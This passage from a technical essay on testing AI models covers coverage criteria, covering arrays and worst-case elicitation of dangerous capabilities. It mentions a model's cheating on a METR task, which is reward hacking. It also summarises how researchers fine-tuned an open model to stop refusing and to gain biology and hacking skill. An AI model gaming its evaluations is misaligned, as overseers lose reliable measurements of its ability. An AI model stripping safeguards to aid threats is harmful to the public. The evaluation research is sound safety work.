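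Antidecomposition implies that a suite can be thorough for a product but not for the model inside it. A customer-service scaffold might pass on only questions about orders, much as the program in the slides passed on only two numbers. If someone moves the same model into a general coding scaffold, they can give it inputs that it never received in the product's tests. The axioms allow results to transfer between the two settings, and rule out only criteria under which they always do.

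### Neuron coverage

In 2017, a testing system called DeepXplore applied structural coverage to neural networks. A network consists of neurons, small units that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output goes above a chosen threshold for at least one test input, much as statement coverage is the share of lines that run. DeepGauge, a 2018 system, measures coverage in more detail. It records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into bands, and counts how many bands the tests reach. It can also count neurons whose output falls outside that range during testing.

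*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports that one group of critics argued that coverage was unrelated to the error rate on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues tried to refute this with a network trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, rather than by counting neurons: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the image was, and which region it fell into when another network compressed it. They then looked for pairs of factor values that appeared in one set of images but not in the other.

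As digits were rotated from upright to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of the training images' pairs missing from the test images rose from 0 to 28%. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because rotation causes both changes. Comparing images at a single angle gives better evidence that gaps in coverage picked out harder images. At 45 degrees, the network got 49% right when every pair in the image had appeared in training, but 18% when at least one pair was new.

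However, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the region factor, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or density. The method worked because one of the factors happened to capture the change that mattered. Someone testing a new model for an unfamiliar danger would have to guess such a factor in advance. The study is also evidence for covering inputs, so it doesn't address the objections to counting neurons.

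In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage on language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and slightly altered their letters or words. Some alterations made the model answer wrongly, and others did not. If coverage tracked errors, adding the texts that caused errors should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones.

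Error-causing alterations raised coverage barely more than harmless ones did. Across eleven settings of seven criteria and three types of model, the harmless alterations alone produced about 95% of the rise that the error-causing ones did. The extra rise from errors is tiny whether one uses the 0.32% in the abstract, the 0.28% beside the relevant table, or the average of the table's entries, which is about 0.23 percentage points. Several of the differences are statistically significant, so errors probably do have a small effect, but most of the rise comes from the text being new.

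At the loosest threshold, the original 5,000 texts activated 100% of the neurons in BERT, one of the older models, and BERT had classified all of those texts correctly. A suite can thus have full neuron coverage without containing any input that the model gets wrong.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. When Ren and colleagues compared suites of varied texts with suites made from slight alterations of a few texts, the coverage criteria ranked them in the expected order in 44 of 55 cases (the paper reports 56, but its tables add up to 55). The criteria also ranked suites with a better balance of categories higher in 30 of 33 cases.

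Coverage measures also helped somewhat in searching for errors. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 made the models fail. When the search kept altering texts that had increased any of three coverage measures, it found 2,045 failures, about 29% more. Searches using only one of the measures found between 1,604 and 1,815. The extra computing took about four and a half minutes for classification but more than two hours for text generation.

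The largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. The tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging sentiment, don't measure dangerous capabilities. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which outside testers often don't have.

### Scoring an agent's coverage

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead measures coverage by what an agent does. Its testing tool reads the logs of an agent's runs and scores five things between 0 and 1. Suppose the team from the invented campaign applies it to one configuration with all 12 tools.

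| What the score covers | What the team finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent called 9 of 12 tools | 9/12 = 0.750 |
| Paths | It took 40 different sequences of actions, out of an estimated 56 | 40/56 = 0.714 |
| States | It reached 30 distinct situations, with a scaling constant of 50 | 1 − e<sup>−30/50</sup> = 0.451 |
| Boundaries | It used 6 of 24 extreme tool inputs, such as an empty list | 6/24 = 0.250 |
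| Models | The team tested the only model it plans to support | 1/1 = 1.000 |

The overall score is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, which is 0.57. An ordinary average would be 0.63. The geometric mean is lower when the numbers are uneven, and it would be zero if the agent had never called a tool.

The total number of paths has to be estimated, because nobody can list them all. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. It takes the number of distinct paths seen and adds a fraction whose numerator is the square of the number seen exactly once and whose denominator is twice the number seen exactly twice. If 16 of the 40 distinct paths seen occurred once and 8 occurred twice, the estimate is 40 + 16²/(2 × 8) = 56. Many one-off paths suggest that many others remain unseen.

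This estimate conflicts with Weyuker's monotonicity axiom. Suppose a team's rule is to cover at least 70% of paths, and the team stops at 71%. One more run then follows a new path. There are now 41 paths, 17 of them seen once, so the estimated total rises to about 59 and coverage falls to 69%. The extra test has made an adequate suite inadequate. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall, although a later proof in the same paper assumes that it never does. The fall is reasonable, since the new run is evidence that the team had underestimated how much it was missing. Weyuker's axiom works best when the set of things to cover is fixed, like the lines of a program.

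The state score depends heavily on the scaling constant, which the tester has to calibrate from earlier runs. The overall score would be 0.62 with a constant of 25 instead of 50, and 0.51 with a constant of 100, so two teams that choose different constants could report noticeably different coverage for identical logs.

The score also describes only a small part of the campaign. *AgentAssay* defines an agent by a fixed prompt, set of tools, model and control logic, so 0.57 is the coverage of a single configuration. The score doesn't account for fine-tuning or type of user. The estimated 56 paths are only those the agent tends to take on the team's own tasks, and a user with different aims could lead it to take others.

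It isn't known whether a higher coverage score means that a test suite finds more faults. Bhardwaj proposes that it does and cites an experiment as support, but its results cover tokens, cost and response times, with no coverage scores or counts of faults. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

### Judging the answers

Adequacy criteria work for programs partly because a program has a finite structure whose parts correspond to things it does. Line 4 of the deletion function grants permission, so if no test has run it, nobody has tested granting permission. A model's weights are finite too, but its neurons don't correspond to behaviours as directly, so a tester can't work out from a list of inactive neurons which behaviours to try next.

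A program has a specification, which makes it possible to tell right answers from wrong ones. Software testers call the difficulty of telling them apart the oracle problem, and it is severe for models because many different answers can be acceptable. People can even disagree about what counts as success. For example, better coverage would not have settled whether METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success.

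Testers can sometimes check a model's answers without knowing the right one by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the answers to related inputs should compare. For example, if a model picks a different answer when the same options appear in a different order, at least one of its answers is wrong. But a model can pass this check by giving the same wrong answer each time. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an expert may have to judge whether a long technical plan would work, and the expert's time may limit the number of tests more than the cost of running the model does.

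Another language model can do the scoring, but it also makes mistakes. Bhardwaj calculates the pass rate by multiplying the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the judge is right. This leaves out wrong answers that the judge accepts, which matter a lot when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of tasks and the judge is right 90% of the time about successes and failures alike. The recorded success rate is then 18%, with 9% from real successes and 9% from failures marked as successes, while Bhardwaj's formula gives 9%.

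Randomness increases the amount of testing required. If a program behaves the same way every time, one run shows what it does with a given input. But a model that misbehaves in 2% of its runs on a task has about a 94% chance of behaving well in all of three attempts. A tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

Bhardwaj therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the verdict is inconclusive because the confidence interval, about 79% to 96%, includes 85%. A 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200. In the invented campaign, running each of the 100 tasks 200 times would cost $200,000 per configuration.

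### Finding gaps and comparing suites

An adequacy criterion can still show what a team has left out. Suppose the team requires every level of every factor to appear in at least one test, with each tool present in some configurations and absent in others. The prompt factor has the most levels, ten, so ten well-chosen configurations would meet the requirement and cost $30,000. Only tests of complete configurations count, so testing the model by itself doesn't cover any of the agent scaffolds.

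By comparison, a suite of 300 configurations might try many prompts, scaffolds and tools, but always on the unmodified model. It would require 30 times as much testing and cover only one of the four fine-tuning states. It may well find more dangerous behaviour, since a good prompt may matter more than fine-tuning, and we can't use the criterion to tell whether it does. But the criterion does show that the larger suite contains no evidence about fine-tuned versions, which a table of pass rates could easily hide. A list of the missing levels is more useful here than a single percentage, because two suites with the same percentage can have different gaps.

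The ten-configuration suite contains at most 10 of the 50 possible pairings of prompt style and scaffold, so it could miss a problem that appears only with a particular pairing. T-way coverage is the criterion that counts pairings or combinations of more factors.

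## Sampling configurations with covering arrays

A two-way interaction is an effect that appears only when two factors take particular levels together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is set to high and the timer to 20 minutes. Testing every pair of power and time settings will find this fault, but a tester who tries each power setting once and each time once could easily miss it.

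A covering array of strength *t* is a set of configurations in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. Testers call an array of strength two a pairwise array. Arrays can be small because each configuration contains many combinations. The invented campaign has 17 factors if each of the 12 tools counts as a factor, so a single configuration contains 136 pairs of levels and 680 triples.

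### Building a small array

Suppose a team wants to vary four factors: the scaffold (a chat loop, ReAct or a planner), the prompt (one line, full notes or a worked example), a web browser (off or on) and fine-tuning (no or yes). These make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 configurations.

Next, the team lists the combinations that cannot occur. The chat loop cannot call tools, so it cannot use the browser, which leaves 30 configurations. The team has to do this before generating the array, because otherwise the array may include a configuration that nobody can run, and its other pairs would go untested.

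The team then chooses *t*. With *t* = 2, it has 36 allowed pairs of levels to cover.

Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate the array. One common method is IPOG, which Yu Lei and colleagues published in 2008. It starts with all nine combinations of scaffold and prompt, one per row, then adds the other factors one column at a time. In each row it greedily picks the level that covers the most pairs still missing, without looking ahead.

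For the browser column, rows 1 to 3 have to be "off" because they use the chat loop. In row 4, "on" would cover two missing pairs (ReAct with the browser, and a one-line prompt with the browser) and "off" would cover only one, so IPOG assigns "on". Ties go to "off". By row 9 no browser pairs are missing, so either level works, and the team picks "off". The fine-tuning column is filled the same way, with ties going to "no".

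| | Scaffold | Prompt | Browser | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat loop | One line | Off | No |
| 2 | Chat loop | Full notes | Off | Yes |
| 3 | Chat loop | Worked example | Off | No |
| 4 | ReAct | One line | On | Yes |
| 5 | ReAct | Full notes | Off | No |
| 6 | ReAct | Worked example | On | No |
| 7 | Planner | One line | Off | No |
| 8 | Planner | Full notes | On | Yes |
| 9 | Planner | Worked example | Off | Yes |

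The array can be checked by confirming that, for any two columns, every allowed pair of levels appears in at least one row. If a new column had left some pairs uncovered, IPOG would have added rows for them. Any pairwise array for this case needs at least nine rows, because scaffold and prompt alone make nine pairs. The array also happens to cover 34 of the 55 allowed triples, or 62%.

### Finding the cause of a failure

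Suppose the team runs all nine configurations and only number 4 shows the dangerous behaviour. No single level can be the cause, since each of the four levels in number 4 also appears in a configuration that behaved well. Two of its six pairs can't be the cause either, because ReAct with the browser also appears in number 6, and the browser with fine-tuning also appears in number 8.

To decide among the other four pairs, the team runs four more configurations, each a copy of configuration 4 with one factor changed. If the behaviour disappears when the team swaps the scaffold or removes the fine-tuning, but persists when it changes the prompt or browser, the cause is ReAct together with fine-tuning. If three of the changes make it disappear, the cause is a three-way interaction, which the pairwise array included by chance.

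At the campaign's prices, the four extra configurations cost $12,000. Changing all 17 factors one at a time would take 17 configurations and cost $51,000.

### The interaction rule

The required *t* depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. The interaction rule is the empirical finding that failures in ordinary software result from a few factors acting together, at most six in the cases studied.

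Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for collecting and storing scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies, including one of medical devices that US regulators had recalled. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had records detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, since only three needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four.

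In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the systems reviewed needed more than six conditions. The researchers counted a condition as necessary when a report was unclear, so some of the most complex browser and server failures may have needed fewer conditions than recorded.

Pairwise tests did less well on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where they found over 80% of two types of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

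The evidence also has a selection problem. Two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions involved, and failures with complicated causes may be the hardest to describe in a report. A failure that needs eight conditions might also never have happened to anybody, and so would not be in any database. The rule therefore describes the failures that people run into, which is less reassuring for a model that a determined actor may spend months trying to misuse than for a web browser.

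Kuhn and colleagues state two conditions for treating *t*-way testing as equivalent to testing everything. Each variable must have a small set of discrete values, and the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. They call the approach "pseudoexhaustive" because most real variables have many values, which testers must first merge into equivalence classes. They recommend strengths of four to six, and also suggest finding the largest number of conditions needed to cause any past failure in similar systems and adding one. If no failure has needed more than four conditions, for example, the team should test all combinations of five.

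### Array sizes for the invented campaign

An array of strength *t* needs at least as many configurations as there are combinations of levels of the *t* largest factors, because no configuration can contain two of those combinations. The campaign's factors have 10, 5, 5, 4 and 4 levels, plus two for each tool, which gives these minimums:

| Strength | Smallest possible array | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
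| 2 | 50 | 15,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 75,000 | $750,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 300,000 | $3 million |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.2 million | $12 million |
| 6 | 8,000 | 2.4 million | $24 million |

A pairwise plan therefore needs at least 15,000 runs, compared with 4.9 billion for the whole list. Arrays are often larger than the minimum. Kuhn and colleagues suggest allowing for two to three times the minimum number of tests, and mention a case where a tool needed 180 tests when the minimum was 100. For triples, three times the minimum would be 750 configurations, which would cost $2.25 million. The team's $1 million covers 333.

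Merging levels into four classes of prompt style and five groups of tools also lowers the minimum to 25 configurations for pairs and 100 for triples. Even an array of 300 configurations would cost $900,000, so the team could afford to cover all triples, provided that the merged levels are alike.

Forbidden combinations cut the campaign's full list of configurations almost in half, but they make the smallest pairwise array slightly larger. Two of the five actor types can only use the unmodified model. Each prompt style needs two configurations to appear with both of them, and three more, with other actors, to appear with each of the three fine-tuned versions. The ten prompt styles therefore need 50 configurations. Pairing each of the other three actor types with the unmodified model takes three more, so the minimum is 53.

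### Random samples

The team could instead pick configurations at random. The rarest triples in the campaign combine a prompt style, a scaffold and an actor type, and a random configuration has a 1 in 250 chance of containing any particular one. With 250 random configurations, the chance of including it at least once is 1 − (249/250)<sup>250</sup>, or about 63%. Raising that to 95% takes 748 configurations. A covering array three times the minimum size would have about as many and would be certain to contain every triple. For combinations of common levels, such as three particular tools all present, the array has almost no advantage, because one random configuration in eight contains them.

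If none of 250 randomly chosen configurations shows the dangerous behaviour, and the tests would have detected it, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of all configurations show it. Up to about 195,000 configurations could still be dangerous. A covering array doesn't support this kind of estimate, because its configurations are not a random sample. Teams should use an array to find problems caused by two or three factors, and a random sample to estimate how common a problem is.

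### Measuring a suite that already exists

Testers can also measure the *t*-way coverage of a suite that wasn't designed as a covering array. They need only a table with one row per test and one column per factor. The four tests below, in which each of four tools is on or off, follow an example in Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

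| Test | Browser | Search | Python | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On | On |

Four tools make six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of levels. Only two pairs, search with command line and Python with command line, have all four covered. The guide's term for this proportion, 2/6 or 33%, is simple coverage. Counting individual combinations instead gives 19 out of 24, or 79%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which measure it uses.

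The five missing combinations include having the browser and search both on, and having the browser and Python both on. Two more tests would cover all five, one with only the browser and search on and one with only the browser and Python on.

As with single levels, a high percentage can hide a gap. The campaign has 1,237 pairs of levels, including forbidden ones, and 144 of them involve one of the three fine-tuned versions. A suite that used only the unmodified model but covered every other pair would have 88% pairwise coverage.

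NIST lists the coverage of several real suites whose designers used ordinary methods. These are some of them, as percentages of the combinations at each strength:

| Suite | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 69.7 |
| Spacecraft control | 94.0 | 83.1 | 66.8 | 53.6 |
| Train control | 83.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 18.0 |

The spacecraft suite had 7,489 tests and 82 variables. Careful engineers can cover most pairs without trying to, but their coverage drops quickly for larger combinations. Six suites for data-analytics software covered between 12% and 65% of pairs.

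Some evidence links this kind of coverage to finding faults, a link that was weak for neuron coverage. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of level combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. The programs were ordinary software, so the study doesn't show that the same is true of AI models.

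### Trials on AI models

Garn, Kampel and Leithner were among the first to try pairwise tests on language models. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), they treated the words of a yes/no question as factors and each word's synonyms as levels. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the answer, so they could score every variant against the known answer to the original question. They tested T5 and LLaMA, two early models, to show that the method was workable.

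Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, used a pairwise array to reduce about 200,000 combinations of prompt, input and settings to 12 when planning tests of a tool that summarises code. They justified covering only pairs by the sparsity-of-effects principle, according to which single factors and low-order interactions account for most of the variation in a result. This assumption is reasonable for choosing a good design, but it is a weaker basis for safety tests because a rare dangerous configuration may hardly affect the average.

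In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a sequence covering array to vary the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the array needed only six (ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB) to include any three options in every possible order. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on eight subjects and counted the questions on which at least one reordering changed its answer. In marketing, its best subject, it answered 88% of the questions correctly but changed its answer on 21% of them.

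On four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 reorderings. The six-order array found 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% of the questions that the full set found. This is good for about a quarter of the work, but the study didn't compare the array with six orders picked at random, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the array's design. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so some of the changes the researchers counted may have been random.

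In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) used results for single factors and pairs to predict results for larger combinations. They disturbed the inputs of five classifiers, for example by blurring an image or adding typing errors to a sentence. Each disturbance had six severity levels, including none, so three disturbances give 216 combinations, 125 of which use all three. They ran the other 91 and trained a small statistical model on the results to predict the 125.

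If the disturbances acted independently, a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy under one and 80% under another would keep 72% under both. The statistical model also learns from pairs that depart from this pattern. The paper reports an aggregate error below 7% with 60–80% fewer model runs. When all three disturbances were severe, however, the error reached about 11 points on at least one task. Training on single factors and pairs gave better predictions than training on the same number of random combinations.

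This would be very useful for the invented campaign, which has enough runs to cover pairs but hardly enough to cover triples. But the disturbances in *TestifAI* come in increasing degrees and mostly make a classifier gradually worse. Scaffolds have no such order, and a new one may let an agent do something it could not do at all before. The method also predicts average accuracy, so it could miss a single combination that behaves very differently from its neighbours.

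*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what covering arrays miss, because the researchers ran the full set of combinations and could check every smaller suite against it. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using 1,500 questions with disturbances to the image, the text or both. The image and the text each had five types of disturbance at four strengths, making 400 joint conditions per question.

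Of the questions it answered correctly with no disturbance and with each of the 40 single disturbances, Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% under at least one joint condition. Qwen3-VL, another of the models, failed 26%. On average, an affected question failed under only about seven of its 400 conditions. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed runs, about 90% failed again, so chance explains little of the result.

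They then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the percentage of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

The pairwise array beat random choice but missed nearly half of the affected questions. This isn't surprising, because each joint condition combines four factors (two types and two strengths) and a failure may depend on all four. That would still be consistent with the interaction rule, since four is fewer than six. But a team that chose pairwise coverage because pairs detected 97% of the medical-device flaws would have been far too confident. Covering every combination of the four factors would require running all 400 conditions.

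Testing only the strongest disturbances also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed on at least one weaker combination.

### Why the rule may not hold for models

Prompts can't be listed exhaustively, so a team that covers every pair of prompt style and scaffold still tries only one or a few texts in each style, and another text might work much better. *TCARD* (2026) makes part of the prompt countable by treating it as 15 optional instructions, such as a role or a request to check the answer. Using exactly three instructions per prompt gives 455 possible prompts, of which the study ran 21 for each design it compared. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so those 21 could cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. Even an array that covered all 105 pairs would miss any instruction that wasn't on the list.

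Small differences in wording may also matter more when many parts of a prompt act together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured interactions inside language models and found that high-order ones, which involve many parts of the input, changed most when the prompt template changed slightly. This makes it harder to assume that two similar prompts are equivalent. It doesn't show that failures require a combination of many configuration factors, because the paper measured interactions within the model's processing of its input.

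Tool use is a sequence of events, and Kuhn and colleagues specifically exclude such sequences. A sequence covering array can list orders in which to call tools, but the tester usually can't make the agent follow them without changing the system being tested.

One factor can also prevent others from being tested. If a prompt style makes the model refuse immediately, the model uses no tools in that run, yet the configuration's pairs of tools still count as covered. Teams should therefore check the logs and count only the combinations that actually occurred.

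One run per configuration is also too few, because a model may misbehave in only a few of its runs with the pair of settings that triggers the behaviour. An ordinary program that fails on a certain pair normally fails every time, so the pair only has to appear once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that arrays for language models may need to contain each combination more than once. The campaign's 300 runs per configuration are plenty if the behaviour can occur on any task, but they include only three attempts if it is specific to one task. Randomness also makes it harder to locate a cause, because one good run doesn't rule out the pairs in that configuration.

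Including a combination in a test also doesn't mean that the team has measured its effect. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) varied four two-level features of a workflow, including how much it branched and whether the agent got a history or a snapshot as feedback. It ran half of the 16 possible conditions, chosen so that every combination of levels for any three features appeared. Still, the design can't separate the interaction between two features from the interaction between the other two, because both produce the same pattern of results. The agent completed 8 of 16 workflows, and the paper treats its results as exploratory.

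Nobody seems to have counted how many factors must combine to cause AI failures, as Kuhn and colleagues did for the NASA reports. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested all 32 combinations of five optional scaffold parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For a small Llama model answering questions that require several facts, the separate effects of the five parts explained 91.6% of the variation in average scores between combinations. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7% but worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fit.

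This suggests that low-order effects dominate, as the interaction rule would predict. But most of the variation came from one part, tools, and an effect with a small share of the variation can still matter, as with map-reduce in Gringras's data. Liu also found signs of a three-way interaction, although its confidence interval barely excludes zero. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. Testers may therefore have to work out again for each model which combinations matter.

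Tests of dangerous capabilities may also need to cover combinations of more factors than software tests do. A program normally works, and one or two bad settings are enough to break it, but a model that fails at a difficult task may succeed only when the prompt, scaffold, budget, fine-tuning, user and a couple of tools are all right. If success needs one particular level of each of the five larger factors and two particular tools, only one configuration in 16,000 would work, and a pairwise array of 50 configurations would have about a 0.3% chance of including one.

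The team's chances are much better if each of those choices also helps a little by itself. The team could then see from the pairwise results which levels raise the score, and combine the best ones into a configuration that the array did not contain. Ackerman and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model for this purpose. Running the combined configuration would cost the invented campaign another $3,000 and would show whether the separate gains add up.

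## Testing only the strongest configuration

A team that thinks it knows which settings help most can skip the sampling and test only the strongest configuration it can build, with refusals removed, the best scaffold, every useful tool and a large budget. If the model still fails at the dangerous task, the team infers that it would also fail in every weaker setup. In the invented campaign, this would cost $3,000, compared with about $49 billion for testing the full list.

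### The two premises

Say that configuration *y* is at least as strong as configuration *x*, written *x* ≤ *y*, when *y* has at least as much of everything: every tool in *x*, at least as many tokens, at least as much fine-tuning for the task, and a user with at least as much skill and money. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score in configuration *x*. The shortcut needs two premises:

- Performance is monotone, so if *x* ≤ *y*, then *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*y*).
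- There is a top, a configuration *T* with *x* ≤ *T* for every *x*.

It follows that *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*T*) for every configuration, so one test of *T* bounds all the rest. This conclusion is called dominance.

Some factors have no natural order. A budget of five million tokens is larger than one of one million, but scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code can't be ranked this way. Suppose the campaign's team can rank only tools, token budgets and actors. It would then need to test the strongest configuration for each combination of prompt style, scaffold and fine-tuning state, which makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 configurations and costs $600,000. That fits its $1 million budget, so even this weaker version would be very useful if monotonicity held.

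Monotonicity, the assumption that more tools or a larger budget never make an agent perform worse, sounds plausible because the agent can ignore a tool it doesn't need and stop before it uses up its budget. A perfect decision-maker would never do worse with more options.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of an open model

For a dangerous capability, the question is whether anybody could get the model to help cause serious harm, so the strongest configuration matters more than the typical one. Testing only the released version can be badly misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. After the researchers trained the model not to refuse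 and improved its ability in biology, it outscored the experts.

OpenAI's safety framework applies the same reasoning to its other models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI as saying that it aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model, so it tests with the highest capability tier of system settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI also says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. It therefore uses the shortcut to choose what to test, but treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

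Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired outputs), specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't have trained such a model from scratch. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training software. One stage of training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving general ability. Further training taught one version to answer biology questions with a web browser, and another to solve hacking contests from a command line.

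In biology, the trained gpt-oss-120b beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal benchmark and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even with this training.

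The researchers also tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, including training on a stronger model's successful runs and having the model choose among several candidate actions at each step. They estimate that none of these would add more than four points. They also estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional contests at least once if given 367 attempts per task, so the four-point figure can't include unlimited retries. Someone searching public code for flaws could retry hundreds of times, but an intruder on a live system probably couldn't without being noticed.

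Wallace and colleagues tested a configuration with strong fine-tuning but a fairly ordinary scaffold. They acknowledge that their agents had only basic browser and terminal tools, although earlier work had found that scaffolds that delegate to subagents can do better. Their training data was small and missed some skills, and an attacker might gain more by adding back the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They also didn't give the rival open models the same treatment, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

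### What a fine-tuned ceiling bounds

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so asking whether it "can" write a working plan means little without a limit on sampling, search and training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within such a limit. They call training elicitation if it makes an accessible behaviour more common, and capability creation if it makes a new behaviour accessible. On this view, the gpt-oss study estimates an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the model with a seven-figure computing budget and similar data, but not with far more money or better data.

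Their framework also suggests that the results of fine-tuning can change abruptly. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses is the original ratio multiplied by *e*<sup>*d*/β</sup>, where *d* is the difference in their rewards. Suppose a dangerous response starts out 1,000 times less likely than a harmless one, and the attacker gives it one more point of reward. With β at 0.2, the ratio becomes 148/1,000, so between the two, the model picks the dangerous response about 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22 to 1, and the model picks it 96% of the time. Real training may not reach the optimum, but a defender who tested only at the higher β would have a poor idea of what a slightly more aggressive attacker could get.

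### More tools, lower scores

Adding tools sometimes improves a model's performance and sometimes worsens it. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested seven systems on 361 computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, with and without a set of 158 special-purpose tools. Normally their software offered the model only the tools relevant to the application in use. Tools raised the overall score of all seven systems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the whole set than with the filtered one.

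| Tools offered to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (mouse and keyboard actions only) | 7.4 |
| Only those for the current application | 20.5 |
| All 158 | 15.5 |

Jia and colleagues think the long list of descriptions made the model less likely to use any tool. A tester who gave the agent every tool would have reported a score 5 points too low. Shuffling the order of the filtered tools raised the score to 22.7%, and ranking configurations by strength would not distinguish the two orders.

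The same paper plots Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy falling sharply as the number of available tools rises. This is weaker evidence, because the plot groups tasks by how many tools could help with each one. Accuracy without any tools also fell as that number rose, so the tasks with more tools were harder.

Whether extra tools help can depend on training. *TimeART* (2026) compared a model trained to use a set of data-analysis tools with one that had no such training, on questions about data that changes over time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

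| | 5 tools | 21 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 43.5 | 40.3 |
| TimeART, trained on the tools | 48.5 | 57.1 |

Monotonicity fails in the first row. Dominance still holds across the table, because the configuration with the most training and the most tools has the highest score. But a team that had only the untrained model and chose 21 tools as its strongest setup would have reported the lowest score in the table.

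Tools also lowered scores in a study of document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make 20 successive edits to working documents and measured how much of the content survived. They reran four models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse, by 6 points on average, and the best, GPT 5.4, fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With tools, the models read two to five times as much text, which may have made it harder to keep track of the document. The scaffold was basic, as the researchers point out, and a better one might have reversed the result.

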